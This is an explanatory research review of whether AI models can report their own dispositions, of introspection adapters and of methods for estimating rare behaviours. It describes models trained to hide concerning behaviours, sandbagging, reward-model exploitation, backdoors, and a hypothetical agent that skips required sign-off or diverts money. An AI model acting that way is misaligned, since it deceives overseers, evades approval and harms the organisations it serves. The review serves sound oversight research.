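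If a model doesn't represent a disposition, training favours a reporter that forecasts it. Let *z* be everything about the model that the reporter can detect. The usual loss for language models is lowest on average when the reporter gives each possible answer *y* the probability P(*y* | *z*). If *z* contains no information about large orders, this probability is the proportion of agents for which *y* is true. More training and more data would only improve the reporter's estimate of that proportion. If all its training answers were confident first-person statements, its answers would be misleading, because "I ask for sign-off on large orders" sounds like self-knowledge even when the reporter would give the same answer for every agent.

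### Introspection adapters

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough attempt to train such a reporter. They built on Goel's method by using a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and a much wider range of behaviours, and by adding a second stage of training. They consider the larger model the most important change.

They began by fine-tuning nearly 700 copies of the model, each to have a known behaviour. Some copies had a harmless quirk, such as mentioning tidal pools in any context. Others played down the risk of fires, always chose the cheapest house, or introduced errors when asked to fix spelling. For most behaviours, the researchers instructed a model to behave in the chosen way, kept the responses in which it did, and fine-tuned a copy on those responses with the instructions removed.

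Each copy then came with a description of its behaviour in the first person, such as "When asked to fix spelling, I introduce additional errors instead". The researchers attached the same adapter to all the copies used in training and trained it to produce the right description for each. If *M* is the original model, Δᵢ the fine-tuning of copy *i* and *A* the adapter, the loss is

*L*(*A*) = −E[log *p*(*y* | *x*; *M* + Δᵢ + *A*)].

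Here *x* is a question such as whether the model has any unusual characteristics, *y* is the description, and the average is over copies and questions. Training changes only *A*. The adapter has to work with every copy, so it can't just memorise one description.

The second stage was meant to reduce invented reports. The researchers kept 10% of the behaviours out of the first stage, collected the adapter's reports on the copies with those behaviours, and had another language model score each report for accuracy from 1 to 10. They paired reports that scored 7 or more with reports that scored at least 2 points lower, and paired true descriptions with descriptions of unrelated behaviours. They then used direct preference optimisation to train the adapter to prefer the better report in each pair.

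The main test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models with concerning behaviours, such as secretly promoting one country's interests, and trained not to admit to them. An AI investigator questioned each model, using one auditing tool, and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. With the introspection adapter, one of the ten guesses was right 59% of the time. The next-best tool reached 53%, and activation oracles, the best tool that reads a model's internals, reached 44%.

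These figures measure success over ten guesses, so they don't give the accuracy of any single report. The adapter produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models. That is impressive for models trained not to reveal this information, and it suggests that much of it was still accessible.

Larger models benefited more from the adapter. In the Qwen3 family, the share of correct reports on new behaviours of familiar kinds rose from 37.7% at 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% at 14 billion. Without the adapter, the share stayed below 10% at every size. Training on seven kinds of behaviour instead of one raised the 14-billion-parameter model's score from 20.5% to 64.4%. On AuditBench, however, its score rose from 1.9% to only 10.0% with five kinds, then levelled off.

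### What the adapters miss and what they invent

Shenoy and colleagues also tested a model trained to exploit the biases of *reward models*, which score an AI's outputs during training. The model had 52 such behaviours, all serving the hidden aim of getting high scores. When asked 100 general questions with the adapter attached, it admitted to 16 of the behaviours, compared with 2 without the adapter, but it never said that it was trying to get high scores.

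An overseer would most want to know that aim, because it would help predict what the model does in untested situations. The adapter had learned to describe one behaviour per model, so finding 16 is better than its training would suggest. But the descriptions it was trained on were mostly of particular habits, and its answers described particular habits too.

The adapters also report behaviours that models don't have. When attached to the original Llama model, which has no implanted behaviour, the adapter often described behaviours from its training set. Training examples also affected reports on two models that other researchers had trained to *sandbag*, or deliberately do badly on tests. An adapter described some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of its reports on these models, compared with 15.8% on AuditBench models that don't sandbag. This is a real difference, and ten other methods had failed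 to identify the two models reliably. But the reports typically said that the model would answer some category of question wrongly unless the user gave a password, and these details came from the adapter's training examples.

This looks like a mixture of reading and forecasting. Something in the sandbagging models raised the rate of such reports, and the adapter then filled in the rest with what was typical of the sandbagging models in its training set. Shenoy and colleagues warn that even the higher rate might come from an incidental similarity to the training models, such as their style of response.

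Reports about the same models also varied with the choice of training models. On one group of AuditBench models, an average of 40.5% of reports were correct when the training set left out harmless role-play, compared with 25.6% when it was included. Part of the difference may be chance variation between training runs. The researchers suspect that the harmless examples made the adapter less likely to report harm. If a reporter relied only on the model it was reporting on, its accuracy should not depend so much on which other models it was trained on.

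Another problem is that some of the descriptions the adapter learned to report may be false. Some of the training copies never showed the intended behaviour when the researchers tested them, especially copies meant to show it only rarely. The researchers kept these copies in the training set with their descriptions unchanged, after finding that removing them made little difference. For such a copy, the "correct" report describes what its fine-tuning was meant to teach, which may not be what it does. Some of these descriptions may still be right, since a rare behaviour could have failed to appear in the tests. But the method never required the description to match the policy, and the two can easily differ for behaviour under new conditions.

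### Whether the adapter brings out knowledge

Shenoy and colleagues believe that their adapters bring out a latent ability rather than teach a new one. Their main evidence is that even very limited adapters improve the model's reports. One adapter changes a single layer of the 14-billion-parameter model and has *rank 1*, so it can only add a varying amount of one fixed direction to that layer's output. It achieved 68.9% of the full adapter's performance. Even adding the same vector every time raised the rate of correct reports to 2.4 times the rate without an adapter.

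They also looked for the information in a model they had trained to add a safety warning to every sentence, with no adapter attached. When they decoded its intermediate activations into words, terms related to this quirk appeared in some of the middle layers and faded before the end. With a rank-1 adapter attached, the terms lasted through to the final layers and the model described the quirk.

This is good evidence for behaviour that fine-tuning instilled. A single direction can't contain descriptions of hundreds of behaviours, so most of a report's content must come from the fine-tuned model. This fits the earlier finding that one constant push can produce both a tendency and an accurate description of it.

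It is weaker evidence that the model *knew* about the behaviour beforehand. Words about safety equipment might appear in the middle layers because the model is preparing to write a warning, which would make them part of the cause of the behaviour. Herrmann and Levinstein's standard also requires the model to use the information as true of itself. Shenoy's group did not test for this and does not claim that its adapters produce introspection in the strict sense.

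The evidence doesn't carry over to agent A. The models in these experiments were trained on hundreds or thousands of examples of what they later reported, and their weights changed accordingly. No training example affected *c*. An adapter that is good at bringing out what A learned in training could make A say fluently that it always asks for sign-off.

An experiment with behaviour that was already in the starting model supports the same conclusion. The researchers took two AuditBench models as new starting points and trained an adapter on copies of each, without asking it to report the AuditBench behaviour. The adapters described that behaviour in 8% and 10% of their reports, compared with 22% and 26% when the researchers added the same behaviours after training an adapter. So adapters can report some behaviours that are not recent changes, but less well. These behaviours, too, came from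 earlier fine-tuning and not from chance.

### Side effects of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that developers never meant to change. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) trained adapters to report such side effects. They downloaded 213 fine-tuned versions of two models, most of them made for other purposes, and tested each on 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, such as fraud or cyberattacks. They then trained an adapter to report whether fine-tuning had made a model safer, riskier or neither in a given category.

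These descriptions came from measured behaviour, so they avoid the problem of labels that say only what the training was for. The hardest test asked about new models and new categories together:

| Method | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Accuracy, Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the fine-tuned model directly | 22.3% | 31.8% |
| A classifier trained on its activations | 45.0% | 47.1% |
| A standard introspection adapter | 47.0% | 43.6% |
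| Always giving the commonest answer | 48.4% | 51.0% |
| An adapter that sees the effect of fine-tuning separately | 56.3% | 51.9% |

The standard adapter did worse than a method that ignores the model. It did better on a score that weights the three answers equally, so it was not simply guessing. The adapter in the last row used a new design, which receives the output of the original weights and the change due to fine-tuning as separate inputs at each layer. This helped with Qwen3, but with Gemma3 it beat always giving the most common answer by less than a percentage point.

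The standard adapter was right about new categories over 60% of the time on models from its training set. It may have learned that a model that becomes riskier in nine categories usually becomes riskier in the others too. That forecast would be sensible and based on facts about the model, but it wouldn't require the model to represent anything about the new category.

### Behaviour that no example showed

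One of the 16 behaviours that the reward-model exploiter reported was one it had not been directly trained to show, but had generalised to from the others. At first sight this seems to be what an overseer hopes for, since the adapter described a disposition that no demonstration had taught.

The model may have learned about the bias from the synthetic documents in its training, if they mentioned it, much as a purchasing agent might read in the company manual how agents treat large orders. Or it may have represented a general aim of pleasing reward models and inferred the bias from that. Both explanations require the model to contain something from which it could derive the answer. We can't tell from a single case which explanation is right, or how often an adapter would succeed with other generalised behaviours.

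In December 2025 Betley and colleagues described *inductive backdoors*, where a trigger produces behaviour that none of the training examples showed. Suppose a company builds a purchasing agent by fine-tuning a language model on the decisions of a real firm from 2010 to 2019, when its buyers always asked for sign-off. The model has also learned, from its earlier training on general text, that the firm abolished sign-off in 2020. If someone tells the model that the year is 2021, it may stop asking for sign-off, even though every fine-tuning example shows a buyer asking for it.

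An introspection adapter would do badly here if it reported what the fine-tuning examples had in common, because it would output "I always ask for sign-off". A report that the model acts like a buyer at that firm would be much more useful, since an overseer who knew the firm's history could work out the rest. Unlike agent A, the model contains the facts from which its later behaviour follows, even if it has never combined them.

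### Separating reading from forecasting

None of these experiments cleanly separates a reporter that reads a model's internals from one that forecasts the model's behaviour, because the models they compare usually differ in training as well as behaviour. A better test would use pairs of agents that a forecaster could not tell apart.

Researchers could fine-tune one language model several hundred times on the same small orders, changing only the random seed. They would give each resulting agent a set of staged large orders and record how often it asked for sign-off. D'Amour's results suggest that the agents might well differ in this. The researchers would then choose *seed pairs*, pairs of agents that behave alike on small orders but differently on large ones. They would train the reporter on some pairs and test it on others, without showing it any large order.

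The reporter should get credit only when it is right about both agents in a pair. A forecaster that gives the same answer for both agents is right about one agent in every pair, so its ordinary accuracy is 50%, but it gets no credit. A reporter that flips a coin for each agent gets both right in about 25 of 100 pairs and is very unlikely to get both right in 40 or more.

A low score could also mean that the reporter was badly trained. To check this, the researchers would need *document pairs*, in which one agent has read a manual telling it to handle large orders alone and the other has read a manual telling it to get approval. These agents should differ in something they represent. If the reporter does well on document pairs and badly on seed pairs, the agents in the seed pairs probably don't represent the difference between them.

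If the reporter does well on seed pairs, the researchers would want to know how. It may have made the agent simulate a large order. They could look for units that become active only when a large order arrives, as *q* does, and hold them at zero while the agent answers. The expected results are as follows:

| How the reporter gets its answer | Seed pairs | Document pairs | Effect of holding the units at zero |
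|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting from what such agents usually do | Never both right | Never both right | None |
| Reading what the agent represents about itself | Near chance, if seeds leave nothing represented | Mostly both right | Little or none |
| Making the agent simulate a large order | Mostly both right | Mostly both right | Accuracy falls |

Another possibility is that the reporter has found a cause of the behaviour that the agent doesn't use as information. A test by Yoshida and colleagues offers a starting point for investigating this. They asked the same question of both models in ten pairs, where one model had become safer and the other riskier in the same category. As one model answered, they copied in activations from the other and measured how far the answer moved towards the other model's answer. The largest effects came from late layers. They chose only pairs that always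 reported correctly, so the test shows how correct reports arise, not how common they are.

The same swap between two purchasing agents would identify the activations the report depends on. The researchers could then apply Herrmann and Levinstein's test for use by changing those activations and checking whether the agent also prepares differently for large orders.

Swaps of this kind need control questions. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) added vectors to a small model's activations and asked whether it detected an injected thought. It became more likely to say yes, but equally likely to say yes when asked whether people can breathe underwater. When they instead asked which of several sentences had received the vector, a general bias towards "yes" could not help, and all but the smallest model still did better than chance. The purchasing experiment could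 likewise use questions about which of two orders the agent would place without sign-off, including some pairs of small orders for which the right answer is neither.

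## Estimating behaviour without relying on the model's knowledge

A company can find out what agent A would do with a £50,000 order without asking A or training a reporter. It can stage such an order, forecast from A's past behaviour, or work out the answer from A's weights. None of these methods requires A to know anything about itself, but each requires something else that the company may not have.

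### Staging the condition

The simplest method is to send a copy of A a fake £50,000 order and watch it skip sign-off. The company can then find where the behaviour changes by repeatedly halving the range. A also skips sign-off at £30,000 and £20,000 but asks at £15,000, so the change lies between £15,000 and £20,000. After the first test, nine orders are enough to locate the change to within £100. This assumes that A's behaviour changes only once as orders get larger. An agent that skipped sign-off only between £31,000 and £32,000 would have passed the first test.

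A clean record gives some assurance about more orders of the same kind. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019), Evan Hubinger supposes that a model has behaved acceptably *n* times and will act *m* more times. If every failure rate was equally likely at the outset, and all the cases come independently from the same distribution, then

P(at least one failure) = *m*/(*m* + *n* + 1).

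After 10,000 orders, all with sign-off, the chance of a lapse is about 1% in the next 100 orders and about 50% in the next 10,000. The formula gives the same figures for A and B, and it doesn't apply once larger orders arrive.

Testers can't stage some conditions. Hubinger describes a model that misbehaves only if its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a huge number published as a challenge to codebreakers. The model can check a proposed factorisation by multiplying, but testers can't write the prompt without first factoring the number. Hubinger also describes a model that misbehaves only if it sees a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. When Hubinger wrote, nobody knew whether such a proof existed, so testers couldn't even have shown that any input would trigger the misbehaviour.

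### Forecasting from a smaller sample

A behaviour may also be so rare that no practical number of tests would show it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, address this by measuring how close each test came to producing the behaviour. Their measure is a prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model will show the behaviour in response to that prompt. A model might refuse every harmful prompt in testing and still have a 1% chance of complying with one of them.

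They convert each probability *p* into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), and take the ten highest scores in the sample. If *S*(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, they fit the line

log *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*

and extend it to rarer prompts. Suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 prompts have an elicitation probability of at least 0.1%, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 at least 1%. Then −log *p* has fallen from 6.9 to 4.6, or by a third. If it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in prompts, the riskiest 1 in 10,000 will reach about 4.6% and the riskiest 1 in 100,000 about 13%.

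Jones and co-authors tested this on requests for instructions for making dangerous substances. Their forecasts of the risk at 90,000 prompts, based on 900 prompts, were within a factor of ten of the true figure 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes they tried, forecasts for the riskiest prompt were that close 72% of the time, and 34% were too low.

They also generated 100,000 sets of instructions for AI assistants and used multiple-choice questions to see whether any would lead a model to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 in the cases that matter most, where no sampled instructions had made the bad answer more likely than the good one. A multiple-choice answer is also weak evidence of what a model would do as an agent.

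The method assumes that the prompts in the sample and those in deployment come from the same distribution. Jones's group did not study what happens when the distributions differ, as they do for the purchasing agents, whose sample has no orders above £10,000. Neither agent has any chance of skipping sign-off on an order of up to £10,000, so there is no trend to extend. Even if the company used the score *s* instead, both agents' scores would lie on the line that reaches 0 at £20,000, and extending it would give a forecast that is right for A but wrong for B. The company could tell the agents apart only if its sample included some orders above £10,000.

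### What past behaviour leaves open

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, asked how much an observer can work out about an agent's choices in a changed environment from its choices in a familiar one. They make strong assumptions in the observer's favour:

- The agent behaves as if it had a causal model of the world and chose whatever that model predicts will bring the most utility.
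- Its beliefs about what each decision does in the familiar environment are correct. They call such an agent *grounded*.
- The observer can see the agent's utility as well as its decisions, and has seen it try every option.

In their main example, an AI chooses between two treatments, and the outcome also depends on the patient's blood pressure. The AI has learned exactly how well each treatment works. It then has to treat patients who also take a second drug, which holds blood pressure at a level that 40% of the original patients had naturally. Bellot and colleagues give two causal models that fit the original data equally well:

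| Share of patients who do well | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original patients, under either model | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the second drug, under the first model | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the second drug, under the second model | 80% | 40% |

An AI with the first model would choose treatment 1, and an AI with the second would choose treatment 0. The AI's past behaviour doesn't show which model it has.

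The data still narrow the possibilities. Among the original patients, 40% had the relevant blood pressure and did well on treatment 1. The other 60% had a different blood pressure, so nobody has seen how they would do on the drug. Treatment 1 could succeed in between 40% and 100% of patients on the drug. By the same reasoning, treatment 0 could succeed in 20% to 80%. An observer can rule out a treatment only if its best possible result is worse than the other's worst. These ranges overlap, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

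This result holds generally for changes that fix a variable at a known value. The ranges are wide if that value was rare in training and narrow if it was common, in which case the observer may be able to rule out some decisions. If the agent knows only that something about a variable will change, but not how, the observer can never rule out any decision, however much past behaviour they study.

Watching the agent in several environments can narrow the ranges, and so can knowing part of the causal structure. Weaker assumptions widen them. If the agent pursues its own stand-in for the observed utility, and nobody knows how the two are related, we can infer nothing from its past behaviour about how it will act in the new environment.

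An observer who knew the agent's own causal model could predict its choice. If the AI had the first model, the observer could calculate that it expects 80% success from treatment 1 and 20% from treatment 0. Bellot and colleagues see this as a reason to work on designing AI systems with known world models, or inferring the models that systems already have. Knowing its world model would also help with the more capable purchasing agent, which has no plan to steal but would divert the money if a large order came. An overseer who knew what that agent wants, and that it believes nobody checks account numbers, could predict the theft before the agent had thought of it.

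It wouldn't help with agent A. The theorem doesn't strictly cover A, which has never skipped sign-off and doesn't choose by predicting consequences. But A and B have identical records, so past behaviour alone can't separate them. Their beliefs about the world couldn't separate them either, because the difference between them lies in *c*, which isn't a belief.

### Calculating rare outputs from the inside

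The remaining option is to use the inside of the model. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, set out the problem for ARC. Given a model *M*, a precisely defined distribution *D* of inputs, and a test *C* that returns 1 when an output is bad, the task is to estimate

P(*C*(*M*(*x*)) = 1), for *x* drawn from *D*,

when this probability is too small to find by running random inputs.

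"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tests methods for estimating how often language models of one, two and four layers rank a particular token highest. The true probabilities, found by running about four billion inputs, lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method was allowed only 65,536 runs.

One approach, *importance sampling*, draws inputs from a different distribution in which the rare output is more common, then corrects for the difference. Suppose one order in a million is for £20,000 or more. The company could generate test orders of which half are that large, and count each skipped sign-off as 0.000002 instead of 1. A would skip sign-off on about 500 of 1,000 test orders, giving the correct estimate of one in a million, and the estimate for B would be 0.

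Wu and Hilton's methods search for the inputs to make more common by following the model's gradients, which show how a small change to the input would affect the output. This would work on A because its score falls steadily as orders grow. The search would move to larger orders until it reached £20,000. On B, the search would stall at £10,000, where the score stops falling.

The other approach, *activation extrapolation*, works from the model's activations on ordinary inputs instead of searching for a bad one. Wu and Hilton's best version collects the final activations on many ordinary inputs and splits each into two uncorrelated parts. It then pairs every first part with every second part, as if the two were independent, and counts how many of the combinations would produce the rare output. The pairing turns 65,536 samples into about four billion artificial ones.

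Importance sampling did better in their tests, and both approaches beat random sampling. Wu and Hilton are still interested in the second approach because a search sometimes can't succeed. If a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, it is infeasible to find an input that gives a particular output, but easy to estimate that output's probability, because a good hash behaves as if it were random.

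Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that searches for inputs that produce the rarest outputs often find none, which makes the estimate 0. Their method breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. A one-in-a-million event might become three steps, each with a probability of one in 100. The method keeps the activations that pass the first step, varies them slightly, and counts how many pass the next. When overestimates and underestimates were penalised about equally, it beat Wu and Hilton's extrapolation method on two of three small models and roughly tied on the third. When underestimates were penalised much more heavily, the older method could do better because it tends to overestimate.

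Neither way of extrapolating from activations would find A's change at £20,000 if it started from small orders. The value *q* is 0 for every small order, so recombining their activations always gives *q* = 0. To find the change, the method has to use the weight *c* itself.

### Reasoning from the weights

For the purchasing agents this is easy. Above £10,000, *p* is 0 and *q* is *x*/10 − 1, so the score is 1 − *c*(*x*/10 − 1). If *c* is positive, the score reaches 0 when

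*x* = 10(1 + 1/*c*).

With *c* = 1, the agent stops asking for sign-off at £20,000. With *c* = 0.5 it would stop at £30,000, and with *c* = 0 it would never stop. If 1% of orders are above £10,000 and those orders are spread evenly up to £50,000, A will skip sign-off on 0.75% of all orders. The company can work this out without sending either agent an order.

ARC wants to do the same for neural networks. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example of how many runs this could save. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if a model's output meets three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. The catastrophe then has a probability of one in 10¹⁸, so finding it by random sampling would take around 10¹⁸ runs. Estimating each condition's probability separately would take about three million runs in total.

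The post also proposes the *matching sampling principle*, a conjecture that for any type of network, some method can estimate a particular network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does in the same time, given a short enough explanation of that network's structure. The method must be *mechanistic*, which roughly means that it never assumes untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose an agent is tested on 100 of a billion possible orders and asks for sign-off on all 100. Sampling would suggest that it always asks, whereas a mechanistic method would count those 100 and estimate the rest from the agent's structure.

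ARC has made progress on networks with random weights. Its paper *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) covers a simple type of network, and its *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes methods that compete with sampling on several random mathematical problems. But overseers care about trained networks and real inputs, and the first paper lists both as open problems.

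The Alignment Research Center also expects that it will have to watch a network being trained, because most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody could learn anything from the finished code beyond its inputs and outputs. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano writes that nobody can yet use an analysis of how GPT-5.6 works to predict how often it will solve simple maths problems. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. The method that works best on agent A is therefore still the furthest from working on a real model.

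### Asking about a description

*Relaxed adversarial training* deals with conditions that nobody can create. In ordinary adversarial training, an adversary looks for inputs on which a model behaves badly, and developers train the model on them. Christiano proposed letting the adversary describe such an input instead of producing it. For example, the adversary could describe "an input containing the factors of RSA-2048", even if nobody can write one.

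In Hubinger's version, the model receives a penalty for the description α that the adversary chooses:

penalty = P(α fits an input in deployment) × P(the model acts unacceptably, given that α fits).

For A, the description might be "an order of £20,000 or more". If one order in 200 fits this description and A always skips sign-off on those, the penalty should be 0.005 × 1 = 0.005. Training to reduce the penalty would lower *c*.

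Hubinger has an *amplified* version of the model supply the two probabilities, for example people working with copies of the model and tools for inspecting it. This overseer would fail if it relied on A's own beliefs. If A thought there was a 1% chance that it would skip, the penalty would be 0.00005, a hundredth of what it should be. Hubinger concludes that the overseer must know more about the model than the model does, and that this depends mostly on better tools for seeing inside models.

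An overseer without such tools can at least stay uncertain. If it knows that *c* starts at 1 in half of all training runs, it can put the chance of skipping at 50%. It would then refuse to approve either A or B, even though B is safe. Hubinger thinks the hardest requirement is to find an acceptable model that is transparent enough for the overseer to be sure it is acceptable.

The company would also have to define unacceptable behaviour. Hubinger's notion of acceptability allows honest mistakes, so buying the wrong printer for £50,000 might be acceptable. The scheme would catch A only if the company had decided that skipping sign-off on a large order is unacceptable.

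### Who thinks of the condition

One could object that all these methods find the change at £20,000 only because someone thought about large orders, and that an overseer who thought of large orders could simply have tested one.

| Method | Does it find A's change at £20,000? | What someone must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Staged orders | Yes, in about ten tests | The idea of testing large orders, and a safe copy of A |
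| Forecasting from a sample | Only if the sample goes above £10,000 | A sample that resembles future orders |
| Past behaviour alone | No | – |
| Importance sampling | Yes, in a few thousand runs at most | A range of orders that includes large ones |
| Extrapolating from activations on small orders | No | – |
| Calculating from the weights | Yes, exactly | A way to analyse the model, which exists only for simple ones |
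| Relaxed adversarial training | Yes, if the overseer can interpret *c* | A definition of unacceptable behaviour, and tools to see inside A |

The reply is largely right, and it applies equally to asking a model about itself. But the methods differ in how precise the tester's idea has to be. A tester who never thought of £50,000 might still try random amounts up to £1 million, and 98% of those would make A skip sign-off. Wu and Hilton suggest something similar for models that behave well only until they detect deployment. An overseer could choose a distribution of inputs wide enough to give every possible situation some small probability, then estimate how often the model does something catastrophic.

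This is much harder with text than with amounts of money. If a particular five-token phrase triggers the bad behaviour, and each token is drawn at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, the phrase will appear at a given position about three times in 10²⁴. No one could find it by sampling, so the overseer would need an estimator that can distinguish such a probability from zero. The definition of a catastrophe would also have to be very strict, because otherwise accidental failures on strange inputs would be far more common than the deliberate one.

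Reading the weights can sometimes reveal the condition itself. The company could list every unit that stayed at 0 throughout A's training and work out what would activate each one. Any order above £10,000 would activate *q*, so the company would know to test large orders even if it had never considered them. In a large language model, the list would be very long. In some layers of the largest model that Voita and her colleagues examined, it would include most of the units they checked. Working out what would activate each one is also much harder than solving for *x*.
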